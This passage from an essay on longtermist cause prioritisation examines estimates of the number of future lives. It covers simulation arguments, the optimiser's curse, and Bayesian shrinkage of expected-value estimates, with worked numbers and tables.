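| Size of the future compared with the next century or two (N/E) | Advantage of far-future work, no simulations | Advantage, F = 10^-6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^4 |
| 10^6 | 10^7 | 5 × 10^6 |
| 10^12 | 10^13 | 10^7 |
| 10^30 | 10^31 | 10^7 |

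Far-future work is still ten million times better, but this advantage stops growing once the future is larger than about 10^12 times the next century. The ten-million limit is very uncertain. Tomasik thought F could be close to 1, which would lower the limit to about 10, or below 10^-15, which would raise it above 10^16.

One objection is that we may well not be in a simulation, and this possibility should dominate the average because far more is at stake if we are not. Tomasik replies that your choice is also the choice of every simulated copy of you, so if simulations are common, the help you give in the present is repeated many times. On this view, giving simulations only a 1 per cent chance raises the limit from 10^7 to about 10^9. Someone who counts only the effects of a single copy can reject the limit.

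Harris's *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* cites Bostrom's estimate that there is around a 20 per cent chance we are simulated. According to the Global Priorities Institute's summary of Teruji Thomas's paper *Simulation Expectation*, the simulation argument is only as strong as our belief that simulated people outnumber unsimulated people. The argument also requires computers to be capable of consciousness. If they aren't, we can't be living in a simulation, but estimates of the number of future lives that count digital minds are also wrong.

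### The optimiser's curse

Even an unbiased estimate tends to be too high if someone picked it because it was the highest. Smith and Winkler named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). If several options are equally good and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, the highest estimate will usually be one that is too high. According to figures quoted in Luke Muehlhauser's post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three options and about two with 30.

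These errors are large if the estimates are uncertain by orders of magnitude. If a donor compares 30 equally good causes, and the typical error is a factor of 1,000, the best-looking cause will typically seem about a million times better than it is. The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options' true values differ a lot. Smith and Winkler confirmed this in 2007, when they corrected some of their simulation results.

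The curse can also change which option looks best if some estimates are much less reliable than others. A commenter in a forum thread on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* worried about this when comparing AI safety research with cash transfers, whose short-term benefits are far better understood. The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, recently discussed the same problem for a wider audience of people choosing between causes.

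### Shrinking an estimate of 10^30

The standard remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, giving less weight to less reliable estimates. *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally* (2011), a post by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explains this with a website that ranks beers. The site gives every beer ten imaginary reviews at the average score of 3.66. A beer with one five-star review then scores 3.78, and one with 100 such reviews scores 4.88.

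Karnofsky proposed adjusting an estimate of how much good an action does by averaging it with a prior, weighting each by 1 divided by its variance (the square of its standard deviation). Dario Amodei worked out the mathematics for him. Suppose that actions have an average value of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims that an action is worth X, with an error whose standard deviation is also X. The adjusted value is X/(X² + 1). A claim of 10 is then worth about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 only about 0.001. In this example, once a claim is above 1, increasing it lowers the adjusted value.

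Karnofsky wrote that the method also works on logarithms, which suit N better because its estimates differ by orders of magnitude. Suppose your prior for N has a median of 10^12 and a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. You then read an estimate of 10^30, and you judge that its error has a standard deviation of nine orders of magnitude. The estimate gets a weight of 3²/(3² + 9²), or 10 per cent, so the median's exponent moves a tenth of the way from 12 to 30, to 13.8. The new median is about 6 × 10^13, some 16 orders of magnitude below the estimate.

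The value of reducing risk depends on the average, which is much higher than the median. If the base-10 logarithm of N has a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, the logarithm of the average is m + 1.15 × s². After the adjustment, s is 2.85, so the average is about 10^23.

| Width of the prior, in orders of magnitude | Weight on the estimate | Median after shrinking | Average after shrinking |
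|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2 × 10^12 | 2 × 10^13 |
| 2 | 5% | 7 × 10^12 | 2 × 10^17 |
| 3 | 10% | 6 × 10^13 | 10^23 |
| 5 | 24% | 2 × 10^16 | 10^38 |

The same method therefore turns an estimate of 10^30 into anything from 2 × 10^13 to 10^38, depending on how confident you were beforehand. In the last row, "shrinking" makes the average larger than the original estimate.

The far tail of the prior matters even more than its width. In the third row, most of the average comes from futures with around 10^32 lives, more than six standard deviations above the centre. Nobody can say whether a normal curve is the right shape that far out. Ruling out everything above 10^20, which has a probability of only 1.5 per cent, would lower the average from 10^23 to about 8 × 10^17. Keeping one chance in 1,000 that the estimate of 10^30 was correct would instead make the average at least 10^27. Karnofsky's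 result that extravagant claims are worth almost nothing depends on a prior whose tail falls off very quickly.

He acknowledged that it is hard to justify a prior, because it is unclear which group of actions to average over. Statisticians can sometimes estimate the prior from the whole set of options, which is called hierarchical modelling. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistician's blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used this approach, as the blogger did in a paper a year after theirs. It works for beers or charities, but we can't look up how many lives other civilisations went on to have. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) criticises the Bayesian remedies that Muehlhauser and Karnofsky proposed.

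A commenter on Muehlhauser's post made the more basic objection that adjusting an estimate just produces another estimate, and shows that the first one was careless. This is right in principle, because someone who had already included all their doubts in the probabilities of each future would have no reason to shrink their estimate. But few published values of N were produced this way. Most are products of a few best guesses, and several contain arithmetic errors of many orders of magnitude.

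Lowering N alone may not change a decision, since every estimate in the table is far above the 17 billion future lives at which spending on AI safety becomes better than spending on bednets. But Greaves and MacAskill's guess about how much AI safety spending achieves is as poorly supported as the estimates of N, and a sceptical prior would lower it too.

### What evidence could check these numbers?

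Nobody can observe the number of future lives, but people can test some of the assumptions behind the estimates. Average lifetime fertility could climb back above two children per woman in several countries within a generation or two, which would make the demographers' 26 billion look much too low. The estimate of 10^27 lives in the Solar System would be more credible if people built a space habitat that ran for decades without supplies from Earth, and raised large families there.

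Survival provides evidence about long-run risk only slowly. If the risk were a constant 20 per cent a century, humanity would have had an 83 per cent chance of surviving from 1945 to now, so its survival is only 1.2 times as likely in a very safe world. Surviving another thousand years would be about nine times as likely in a very safe world as at 20 per cent risk a century.

Astronomers may find relevant evidence sooner by searching for intergalactic civilisations. Ord, in *Research*, lists a 2021 paper on what such a search would imply for estimates of human survival and travel speed. Finding such a civilisation would show that expansion on that scale is possible, which would raise the probability of the largest futures, though humanity would have to share the galaxies.
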